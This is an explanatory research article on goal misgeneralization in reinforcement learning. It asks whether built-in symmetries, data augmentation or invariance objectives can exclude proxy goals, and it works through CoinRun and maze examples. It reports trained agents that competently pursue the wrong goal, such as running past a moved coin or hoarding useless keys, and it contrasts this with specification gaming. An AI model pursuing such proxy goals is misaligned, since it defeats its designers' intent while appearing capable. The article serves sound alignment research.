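# Can built-in symmetries and invariances prevent goal misgeneralization?

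## Goal misgeneralization, and three ways to build a symmetry into a model

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. It is one kind of out-of-distribution failure, meaning a failure on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. One proposed family of remedies builds a symmetry or an invariance into the model, so that certain changes to its input either leave its output unchanged or change it in a fixed, known way.

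The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether game-playing agents cope with levels they have not seen. Each level is one instance of the agent's task, an obstacle course with the character starting at the far left, a single coin at the far right, and stationary and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character touches an obstacle, reaches the coin, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives any reward. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the number of different levels is practically unlimited.

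Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts toward those that bring reward. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, they moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports a similar result from a retrained agent, which ended up jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

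Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze game. A mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner.

The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of each level rather than simply to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin in the same agent. A designer who guarded only against wall-seeking would have missed the agent's tendency to move right.

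### What counts as goal misgeneralization

An agent in changed conditions can also lose its skill, and die at the first obstacle or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes through a test level. Either an agent pursuing some reward function R produced the path, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is an average over candidate reward functions, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is the prior weight on R. The probability under the second, p_dev(τ), is the same average over devices. A policy (the rule by which the agent picks actions) misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

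In a grid world small enough to compute both sums, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that paths toward the goal's old position came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for randomly wandering paths. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings, so the diagnosis for CoinRun is based on watching what the agent does.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would let it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not assume that the model has desires or represents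 a goal internally. Its capability requirement is stricter than any in Langosco and colleagues' version. It excludes an agent that chases the wrong object because it could not have reached the right one, since that agent has a capability problem.

Their running example shows both failures in one agent. It learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the terrain skilfully and followed the bot. It kept doing so despite repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards.

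A badly specified reward is also a different fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes specification gaming as the case where the feedback is wrong, so undesirable behaviour earns a high score. The CoinRun agent's feedback was correct throughout, and the agent scores badly by it once the coin moves. But the feedback did not contain enough information to single out one goal. Rewriting the reward function would not have helped, since "10 points for the coin" was already right.

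### True goals, proxy goals and distinguishing levels

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills; otherwise it memorizes action sequences and fails through incompetence. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended objective in training and diverge from it later. They regard both conditions as weak, because almost any realistic task meets them. The outcome then depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They expect agents to favour proxies that rest on simpler features or that the agent achieves more often along the way.

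*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on such leanings. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, each agent on one goal object or on two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new settings. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to influence the agents more than colour did, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. This ranking of features is not universal. The agents all shared one network design and one algorithm, and in another maze, used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent usually followed colour over shape.

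Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply vocabulary that makes the problem precise. The true goal is the goal that the designer intends and that the training reward correctly encodes. A proxy goal is a different goal that favours nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Write V_true(π, θ) for the reward that policy π can expect in level θ under the true goal, and V_proxy(π, θ) for the same under the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

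argmax V_proxy(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V_true(π, θ)

A level is distinguishing if some behaviour that is best for the proxy is not best for the true goal. When the coin is at the right-hand end, running right is an optimal way to get it, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the coin is on a side platform, an agent can run right and miss it. The definition is deliberately one-sided because it is meant to pick out the levels in which training can penalize pursuing the proxy. Langosco and colleagues' original training set had no such levels.

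They then trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in a growing share of the training levels, and counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced these failures, and larger shares reduced them further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm in an appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization*, but varied the range of coin positions instead. Scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

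The 2% threshold does not hold in general. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the corner maze, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In another maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues also widened the region of their maze where the cheese could be, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. All these experiments test goals directly, and in all of them the designer could produce distinguishing levels. Symmetry methods are attractive when the designer cannot produce such levels or does not know which levels would distinguish the goal from the proxy.

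### Symmetry groups, invariance and equivariance

Suppose a picture has three by three cells, with a mouse in the middle and a piece of cheese in the cell directly above it. The clockwise turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a symmetry group, which is a set of reversible transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in a row. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) defines the orbit of a picture as everything the group can turn it into. This picture's orbit has four pictures, with the cheese above, right of, below and left of the mouse. A picture with the cheese in a corner cell belongs to a separate orbit, because none of the turns moves an edge cell to a corner.

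Now consider two questions about each picture: how many steps away is the cheese, and which way should the mouse move?

| Clockwise turn | Position of the cheese | Steps to the cheese | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | above the mouse | 1 | up |
| 90° | right of the mouse | 1 | right |
| 180° | below the mouse | 1 | down |
| 270° | left of the mouse | 1 | left |

The step count is invariant, meaning it stays the same when the picture turns. For a function f, an input x and any transformation g in the group, f(gx) = f(x). The best move is equivariant, meaning it turns with the picture: f(gx) = g f(x), where g turns a picture on the left side and an arrow on the right. An agent's choice of direction usually needs to be equivariant, because a mouse that made the same move however the picture was turned would miss the cheese in three pictures out of four.

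Image recognition uses both properties. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the layers of a convolutional network, the classic design for images, are equivariant to shifts. If a cat in the image moves two pixels, the layer's output moves with it. A final pooling step then discards position, so the label "cat" is invariant.

The mathematics does not determine which group suits a task. A tissue sample can land on a microscope slide either way up, so its mirror image means the same thing, but mirroring a road sign can change its meaning. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) note in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that a model that treats all rotations of a handwritten digit alike discards most of what distinguishes a 6 from a 9.

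### Three methods

An equivariant architecture builds the symmetry into the model's structure. An ordinary convolutional layer applies a small filter with the same weights at every position of the image, so shifting the input shifts the output. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended this to rotations and reflections by using the same weights for rotated and reflected copies of each filter. The equation f(gx) = g f(x) then holds for any weights, before and after training, even on images unlike any in the training data. However, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that in practice, sampling images on a pixel grid disturbs the shift symmetry of convolutional networks, so much that a trained vision transformer, which lacks the built-in constraint, can be more shift-equivariant.

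Data augmentation changes the training examples and leaves the architecture as it is. The designer applies random transformations from the group to the training inputs and trains the model on the transformed copies. If the answer is invariant, each copy keeps its label, as in the formal account in *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (2026). If the answer is equivariant, the label must be transformed too, so the picture with the cheese on the right is labelled with the move "right". The model learns the symmetry only approximately. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measures the error. A network with rotation built in violated the equivariance equation by a few parts in ten million, which is rounding error, while an ordinary network trained on the full range of rotated data violated it by 0.05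 to 0.08. In a larger model that predicts its own internal states, augmentation left an error of 11.4, against 4.4 for a network without any augmentation. These figures measure how closely a model obeys a symmetry and have no direct bearing on which goal an agent learns.

With invariance-seeking objectives, the designer supplies several training environments, meaning data sources or conditions that differ from one another, instead of specifying a transformation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the best-known version, IRM, which searches for an internal representation of the data such that the same classifier, applied to it, is optimal in every training environment. This representation is intended to drop spurious features, which predict the label or reward in training but not reliably elsewhere. "Invariance" here means that a statistical relation stays the same across environments,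 and it involves no group or orbit.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, states that the method requires spurious relations to vary across training environments while the relevant ones stay the same. Suppose the coin lies at the right-hand end in 95% of the levels in one batch and 70% in another. The link between the end of the level and reward then differs between batches, while the link between the coin and reward does not. In the original CoinRun training set, both links held in every level, so no way of sorting the levels into batches would have separated them. Langosco and colleagues suggested that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward, but did not test it.

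### Removing a goal, or making it less likely

Wilson distinguishes restriction biases, which remove solutions from the set a model can represent, from soft inductive biases, which keep every solution available but favor some over others. He argues for soft biases on grounds of accuracy. A model with a soft bias toward a symmetry often does as well as a fully constrained one when the symmetry is exact, and much better when it is only approximate. But a soft bias also leaves solutions with the wrong goal available, and average accuracy does not capture the risk that training may still find one.

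Some of the policies a network can represent score near the maximum in training. In CoinRun, these include one that seeks the coin and one that runs right, and inductive bias led training to the second. An equivariant architecture restricts which policies the network can represent. Augmentation changes which policies score well by adding examples, and an invariance-seeking objective changes the score itself. Each of the three may either remove the policy that pursues the proxy from these high-scoring policies, so that training can no longer find it, or leave it among them and only make training less likely to find it.

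## When a symmetry rules out a wrong goal and when it cannot

A designer can often work out before training whether a symmetry will remove a given wrong goal. The answer depends on what the transformations do to the true goal and to the proxy goal. The criterion below is an original derivation from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definitions of true goals, proxy goals and distinguishing levels, and from a standard theorem about decision problems that have a symmetry.

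### One level fixes the rest of its orbit

A policy π takes a level θ and a state s, meaning where everything currently is in that level, and returns a probability for each action. A symmetry group transforms levels, states and actions together, so a quarter-turn of a maze also turns the move "up" into "right". The policy is equivariant if, for every transformation g in the group,

π(gθ, gs) = g π(θ, s)

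The equation holds even for transformed levels that never occurred in training, so what the policy learns on one level determines its behaviour on every transformed version of that level.

Two more conditions turn this fact about actions into a fact about reward. The group must preserve the dynamics, so that a transformed move has the transformed consequences. Quarter-turns do this in a maze but not in CoinRun, where gravity pulls the character down. The true goal must also give the same reward for a move and for its transformed copy. Every path through θ then has a copy in gθ that is equally probable and earns the same reward, so

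V_true(π, gθ) = V_true(π, θ)

The highest attainable reward is also equal in the two levels, so an equivariant policy that is optimal in a training level is optimal in every level of its orbit, and a policy that falls slightly short in training falls short by the same amount in the copies. For levels outside these orbits, the equation only guarantees that the policy earns the same reward in a level and its copies, and that reward may be low.

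### The exclusion criterion

A goal respects a symmetry if some equivariant policy is optimal for that goal on every level. Otherwise, the goal breaks the symmetry. A symmetry excludes a proxy if some equivariant policy pursues the true goal on every level but none pursues the proxy on every level. This requires the true goal to respect the symmetry and the proxy to break it.

To apply this, a designer can transform a training level and check whether any of the copies is distinguishing. In such a copy, an equivariant policy that earns full reward in training must act optimally for the true goal, so it cannot follow a path that serves the proxy but loses reward.

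A symmetry constraint can itself produce a wrong goal if the true goal lacks that symmetry, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer wants the mouse to return to the top-left corner, and the cheese happens to lie there in every training maze. A rotation-equivariant mouse can earn full reward in training, but when a maze is rotated so that the cheese is at the top right, the mouse must go there instead. This error does not show up in the training reward.

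*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains why training gives no warning that a built-in symmetry is wrong for the goal. The paper calls a symmetry incorrect for an input if the transformed copy also occurs in the data but needs a different answer from the one the symmetry requires. An incorrect symmetry makes some error unavoidable. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs in the same orbit make up 30% and 40% of the data and have different labels. An invariant classifier must give both the same label, so it gets at least 30% of the data wrong. The symmetry is extrinsic if the transformed copy never occurs in the data, and it then forces no such error. The theory concerns accuracy and assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. It therefore does not cover rotated mazes that were absent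 from training but may appear later, and it is only when they appear that it matters whether the designer was right about the goal.

### Why a symmetric proxy survives

If the proxy also gives the same reward for a move and its transformed copy, an equivariant policy can pursue the proxy everywhere and still earn full reward on every non-distinguishing level. The proof takes five steps and assumes finite sets of levels, states and actions, and a finite group that preserves the dynamics.

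1. Let V\*(θ, s) be the most proxy reward that any policy can expect from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. It satisfies the Bellman equation, V\*(θ, s) = max over actions a of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(θ, s′)], where s′ is the next state. Transforming the level, the states and the action changes neither the rewards nor the probabilities, so V\*(gθ, gs), viewed as a function of θ and s, satisfies the same equation. The equation has only one solution. Hence V\*(gθ, gs) = V\*(θ, s).
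2. Let Q\*(θ, s, a) be the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. It depends only on rewards, probabilities and V\*, so Q\*(gθ, gs, ga) = Q\*(θ, s, a).
3. The best actions in the transformed state are therefore the transformed best actions. If A\*(θ, s) is the set of best actions, A\*(gθ, gs) = gA\*(θ, s).
4. Let the policy u choose evenly among the best actions. The sets in step 3 have the same size, so u gives ga in the transformed state the same probability as a in the original. It is equivariant, and it is optimal for the proxy because it takes only best actions.
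5. By the definition of a non-distinguishing level, u is also best for the true goal there, so it earns full reward.

Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, prove the first four steps for the goal the agent is rewarded for. They use the result to argue that building in a symmetry does not sacrifice optimal performance. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem under the same two requirements, on reward and on dynamics, and *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning for Clifford Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (2026) uses a similar argument for relabelling the parts of a quantum circuit. The reasoning does not require the goal to be the intended one, so it also applies to a symmetric proxy.

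Step 4 chooses evenly in order to handle ties. Suppose a maze is symmetric about a diagonal through the mouse and the cheese, and "up" and "right" are equally good first moves. Reflecting the maze about that diagonal leaves the state unchanged but swaps the two moves, so an equivariant policy must give them equal probability.

The policy u also loses reward on every distinguishing level, because it may take any of the proxy's best actions, and at least one of them is not optimal for the true goal. Adding a very small share of distinguishing levels to training may not eliminate u. If these levels make up a share α of training and rewards lie between 0 and 1, u loses at most α on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a proxy-seeking policy can count as nearly optimal when α is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, and so can u.

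### Cheese in the corner

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, a mouse moves up, down, left or right on a 13 by 13 grid and earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. During training the cheese is always in the top-left cell. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the one by 0 degrees) and four reflections. All eight preserve the way the mouse moves and the reward for cheese, so they also preserve the true goal.

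The goal "go top-left" breaks the maze's symmetry. *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2024) describes how to make any policy equivariant by averaging its choices over all the transformed versions of a state. In the open middle of an empty maze, a mouse heading top-left might move up or left with probability one half each. Averaging over the eight symmetries gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter. The mouse then wanders at random and loses most of its reward, so training should select against this policy.

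However, symmetry extends this lesson to only a few positions. The eight transformations map the top-left cell only to the four corners, because two transformations lead to each corner. A rotation- and reflection-equivariant mouse with full training reward is therefore guaranteed to find the cheese in only 4 of the 169 possible positions. The transformations divide the 169 cells into 28 orbits, and training covers one of them.

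The rule "go to the corner that has the cheese" fits all four positions. We can extend it to other mazes by sending the mouse to the corner nearest the cheese, choosing with equal probability between tied corners. This proxy respects all eight symmetries and earns full reward in every training maze and every rotated or reflected copy. When the cheese is not in a corner, the mouse reaches it only if the cheese is on its way. If the cheese is in the upper-left part of the maze, this mouse goes to the same corner as one that had learned "go top-left".

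### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun has two obvious candidate symmetries, sideways shifts and left-right mirroring. A shift moves everything in the level by the same distance and leaves the actions unchanged. A policy of moving right and jumping over obstacles already prescribes the same action in a level and its shifted copy. Shift symmetry doesn't rule out the proxy goal of gaining distance to the right, because a shift leaves that distance unchanged. It also doesn't rule out the proxy goal of reaching the end wall, to which the critic of Langosco and colleagues' agent assigned high value, because the wall shifts with everything else. The coin stays next to the wall in every shifted copy, so no copy distinguishes the goal of getting the coin from either proxy.

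Shifts form an exact group only if the level has no edges, but the edges do not help rule out the wrong goal, because moving the whole level never separates the coin from the wall. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent had convolutional layers, which are approximately equivariant to shifts, and it still ran past the coin. This is only a partial test, because the ordinary dense layers that follow do not preserve the symmetry.

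Mirror symmetry constrains the agent's goal more. Mirroring swaps left and right in both the picture and the actions but leaves gravity unchanged. In the mirrored copy of a training level, the character starts at the far right and the coin lies at the far left. An equivariant agent that earns full reward in training must run left in that copy, so the constraint excludes "always move right".

Mirror symmetry rules out "move right", but an agent can still learn "move to the end farthest from the start". The coin lies at that end in both the original level and its mirror image, which make up the whole orbit, so neither level distinguishes the new proxy from the goal of reaching the coin. In levels with the usual orientation, the far end is the right-hand end, so the two proxies produce the same behaviour. If a tester moved the coin to a side platform, an agent that had learned the surviving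 proxy would run past it, just as the original agent did.

### Cheese on a dish

In another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, the cheese and a dish are always at the same random location during training. Later they may be in different places. Collecting the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes to the dish first never gets the cheese.

In every training level the cheese is on the dish, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the level moves both to the same cell, and the new level is also non-distinguishing. Both goals respect the rotations and reflections, so the proof applies directly. A mouse that is equally likely to take any of the shortest paths to the dish is equivariant and earns full training reward, but has the wrong goal.

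*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) treats all state-action pairs in an orbit as a single abstract pair, so the agent in effect solves a smaller problem and applies the solution to the full one. In the dish maze, the cheese and the dish still share a cell in the smaller problem, so it is just as ambiguous as the original. To separate them, a designer would need a transformation that moves the dish but not the cheese, and choosing that transformation requires already knowing that the dish does not matter.

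The same reasoning applies to other proxies that refer to objects instead of places. In a game that Langosco and colleagues call Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. Rotating the maze changes neither the number of keys nor the number of chests, so building in rotational symmetry would not rule out the goal "collect keys". Symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts can rule out proxies tied to a fixed place or direction, such as "top-left" or "right", but not a preference for a colour or a kind of object.

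### Why full augmentation has the same limit

Full augmentation trains the agent on every transformed copy of every training level. An agent is optimal for the true goal throughout the orbits of the original levels if it earns full reward on all of these copies, or if it is equivariant and earns full reward on the original levels alone. If one of the copies is distinguishing, both augmentation and equivariance rule out the proxy-seeking paths that lose reward in it. If the proxy respects the symmetry, none of the copies is distinguishing, and the policy u meets both conditions. For example, rotating the dish maze only produces more levels with the cheese on the dish.

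The methods differ outside those orbits. After full augmentation in the corner maze, a mouse could still go to the cheese when the cheese is in a corner and to the top left otherwise. An equivariant mouse cannot follow that rule, because when the maze is rotated, it must go to a different corner. But it could still go to the corner nearest the cheese. Exact equivariance therefore rules out some wrong policies that augmentation allows, but it doesn't guarantee that the mouse will find cheese in new places.

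Theory on very wide networks supports the idea of a common limit, though it covers predictions, not goals. In *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2024) compared ensembles of ordinary networks trained with full augmentation to ensembles of matching group-convolutional networks trained without it. For infinitely wide networks and a squared-error loss, they proved that the two ensembles' average predictions agree at every training step, even on inputs unlike the training data, up to small corrections that depend on the learning rate. In experiments on small images with quarter-turn symmetry, the two averages drew closer as the ensembles grew.

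These results describe averages over many networks, but a designer normally deploys only one. Misof and colleagues point out that most individual networks trained with augmentation are not equivariant. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) finds that even the average is only approximately equivariant when networks have finite width, or when a continuous group has more transformations than augmentation can cover. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the average can be exactly equivariant for finite networks too, provided that their starting weights are symmetric and their architecture meets a further condition. A single agent trained with augmentation can therefore fail to be exactly equivariant, and even exact equivariance would not rule out proxy goals that share the symmetry.

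### Excluding a proxy and making it less likely

The proof shows that a wrong policy remains possible, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same distinction about their own theorem, which deliberately leaves out inductive bias. A defender of symmetry methods can reply that a symmetry may make the inductive bias favor the true goal even when it rules nothing out.

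Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, supply a formula that shows what this would take. They study an idealized learner that weighs policies by how well they perform and how complex they are. After n training episodes, the learner favours policies with a low value of

F ≈ nG + λ log n

where G is regret, the shortfall from the best attainable reward. The coefficient λ measures how complex a policy is for the network that has to represent it. It is low when a relatively large volume of weight settings produces nearly the same performance.

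When the true goal and the proxy both give zero regret in training, the first term is zero for both. The learner's odds of choosing the proxy over the true goal then grow roughly as n^(λ_true − λ_proxy). If the exponent is 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 episodes multiplies the odds by about ten, so more training of the same kind makes the proxy more likely. A symmetry that excludes neither policy can reverse this preference only by making the true goal simpler than the proxy for the constrained network. If it only reduces the difference in λ, the odds still shift toward the proxy, but more slowly.

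Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a smaller version of the corner maze, with 11 by 11 open cells. In one experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose, so the corner-seeking policies were simpler than the cheese-seeking one. It is still unclear how closely ordinary gradient training follows the idealized learner.

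The defender's reply is somewhat persuasive for the corner maze. A rotation-equivariant network cannot represent "move up or left" as a rule for all mazes. Among the policies that remain, "go to the cheese" depends only on where the cheese is, while "go to the corner nearest the cheese" also depends on where the corners are, so the true goal may well be simpler. But Elliott and colleagues used an ordinary convolutional network, and their measurements do not show which of the two policies would have the lower λ in a rotation-equivariant one.

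The reply is much weaker in the dish maze. The mouse observes the maze as a stack of grids, called channels: one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and six identical ones for the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish channel to encourage agents to rely on it. While the cheese and the dish share a cell, their seven channels are identical, so gradient descent makes the same change to the first-layer weights for each. When the two objects separate, the dish's six channels together carry six times as much learned first-layer weight as the cheese's one. A rotation constraint shares weights among positions and treats all seven channels alike, so this ratio is the same with or without it. If the dish had only one channel, the two objects would be interchangeable in training, and the constraint would favor neither.

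Experiments with simpler models confirm that building in a symmetry can change which solution training finds when several fit the data. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) found that equivariant linear classifiers converge to solutions built from few of the basic patterns into which the symmetry group decomposes a signal. Fully connected linear networks showed no such tendency. This tendency has no evident connection to the intended goal, though. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reports that an extrinsic symmetry can help a model learn, and Wang and colleagues later showed that it can also be harmful. Both findings are about task performance and don't compare the goals that models learn.

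A network can also learn a shortcut instead of the correct rule when it is able to represent both, if the shortcut is strong enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent. The correct label depends on whether exactly one of two bits is on, so neither bit predicts it alone, but the data also contain a spurious feature that correlates with the label by itself. This feature suppresses the correct rule, and it always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. That case resembles a training set with no levels that distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut.

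The exclusion criterion applies to this example as well. If "on" is +1 and "off" is −1, reversing the sign of every input flips both bits. This preserves whether exactly one bit is on, so the correct label stays the same, but the spurious feature changes sign. A network that is invariant to this reversal cannot use the sign of the spurious feature to predict the label, however strongly training would otherwise favour it. If the symmetry reversed only the two bits, the shortcut would also be invariant, and the network could still learn it.

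## How much data a symmetry saves, and what that says about goals

The usual argument for building in a symmetry is that the model needs fewer examples. An ordinary learner must learn from data that a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. A learner that can represent only rotation-invariant functions has a smaller set to search, and each labelled picture also determines its answer for every rotated copy of that picture. Several theorems quantify this saving, but they all concern prediction error, so applying them to goals requires a further argument.

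### Searching only the symmetric functions

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split any function into a symmetric part, which is its average over the orbit of the input, and a remainder, which averages to zero over every orbit. For rotations of the plane about a point, the symmetric part depends only on the distance r from that point, so a function such as r³ cos θ has a symmetric part of zero. They prove that if the true function is invariant, and an input and its transformed copy are equally likely, a model's expected squared error exceeds that of its symmetric part by exactly the mean square of the remainder. The remainder therefore only adds error, and an unconstrained learner needs data to shrink it.

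In linear regression, the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features, fitted to n examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². For independent Gaussian features and n > d + 1, averaging the fitted model over the group lowers its expected error by σ² · dim A/(n − d − 1), where dim A is the number of independent directions in weight space that averaging removes. If the group contains every reordering of the features, averaging makes all the weights equal, so dim A is d − 1. If the group only flips the sign of one feature, dim A is 1.

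Lawrence and colleagues work out the error of a model that uses only the d₀ invariant features from the start. Leaving aside the noise that no model can predict, the expected errors are

without the constraint: σ²d/(n − d − 1)

with invariant features only: σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1)

With d = 100, d₀ = 25 and n = 301, these come to 100σ²/200 = 0.50σ² and 25σ²/275 ≈ 0.09σ². The unconstrained model would need 1,201 examples to reach the second figure, about four times as many.

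Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the analysis to smooth non-linear functions. A finite group effectively multiplies the number of examples by the number of transformations in the group, so the eight symmetries of a square would multiply the data by eight. A continuous group can also lower the dimension of the problem. On the surface of a sphere, a function that is invariant to rotation about the poles depends only on latitude, so the problem has one dimension instead of two. If the function has two square-integrable derivatives, ten times as much data then cuts the error bound by a factor of 6.3 instead of 4.6. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They assume uniformly distributed inputs, which makes an input and its transformed copies equally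 likely, but state that the results extend to non-uniform data.

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches the full factor, the size of the group, only as the data grow. Measurements are less tidy than the theory. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to label points on a ring whose pattern repeats up to 12 times per turn. The slope Adly measured should equal 1 if doubling the group doubles the saving. Adly estimated 1.28, but the more cautious uncertainty interval ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with finer steps gave −0.82. The clearest result was that averaging over the same number of rotations at the wrong angles did worse than using no constraint.

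### When some orientations are more common than others

Real data often violate the assumption that an input and its transformed copy are equally likely. Lawrence and colleagues call this distributional symmetry breaking. A baseball may appear in a photograph at any angle, but a coffee mug usually stands upright. The label "mug" is still invariant to rotation, even though some angles are more common than others. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) also warns that a symmetric model may not generalize better in practice if the data lack the symmetry.

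Lawrence and colleagues treat the handwritten 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look alike when turned. In their terms, the labelling is symmetric but the data are not, because people write both digits upright. An ordinary network can therefore use orientation to tell them apart. Training on rotated copies removes this cue, because some of the copies look like 9s but are labelled 6.

An equivariant network loses the cue without ever seeing a rotated copy. If the loss is also symmetric, then for any weights

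loss(f(gx), gy) = loss(gf(x), gy) = loss(f(x), y)

Rotating each training image by a different amount would therefore leave the loss and its gradient unchanged. Gradient descent from the same starting weights would produce the same network, so the original orientations cannot have influenced it.

Lawrence and colleagues measure how lopsided a dataset is by applying random transformations to half of it and training a classifier to tell the two halves apart. An accuracy of 50% on held-out data means the classifier found no preferred orientation. With random quarter-turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the transformed images are rotated by 0 degrees and look like originals.

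The test found strong preferences in every benchmark tested. It scored 86.9% on the MNIST digits, 93.9% on Model40, a set of three-dimensional shapes such as furniture, and 98.3% on QM9, a set of 133,000 small molecules. The software that generated the QM9 molecules aligns them by default. In simulations of single molecules, the score ranged from about 80% for ethanol to 98% for aspirin. For molecules on catalyst surfaces it was 99%, probably because the surfaces all lie in the same plane. For crystals written as text for a language model, the score was 95% under shuffling of their atoms. The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, but the model's developers had found that shuffling made its output worse.

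Lawrence and colleagues then compared methods on the original, unrotated test data:

| Task | Measure | No augmentation | Augmented training | Equivariant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40 shapes | accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM9, size of dipole moment | error (debye) | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
| QM9, heat capacity | error (cal/mol K) | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.110 |
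| QM7b molecules, dipole vector | error (atomic units) | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

Built-in symmetry reduced accuracy a lot on ModelNet40 and a little on MNIST, but it usually helped on molecules, even though QM9, a molecular dataset, is the most asymmetric of these datasets. A dataset's degree of asymmetry therefore does not predict whether built-in symmetry will hurt performance.

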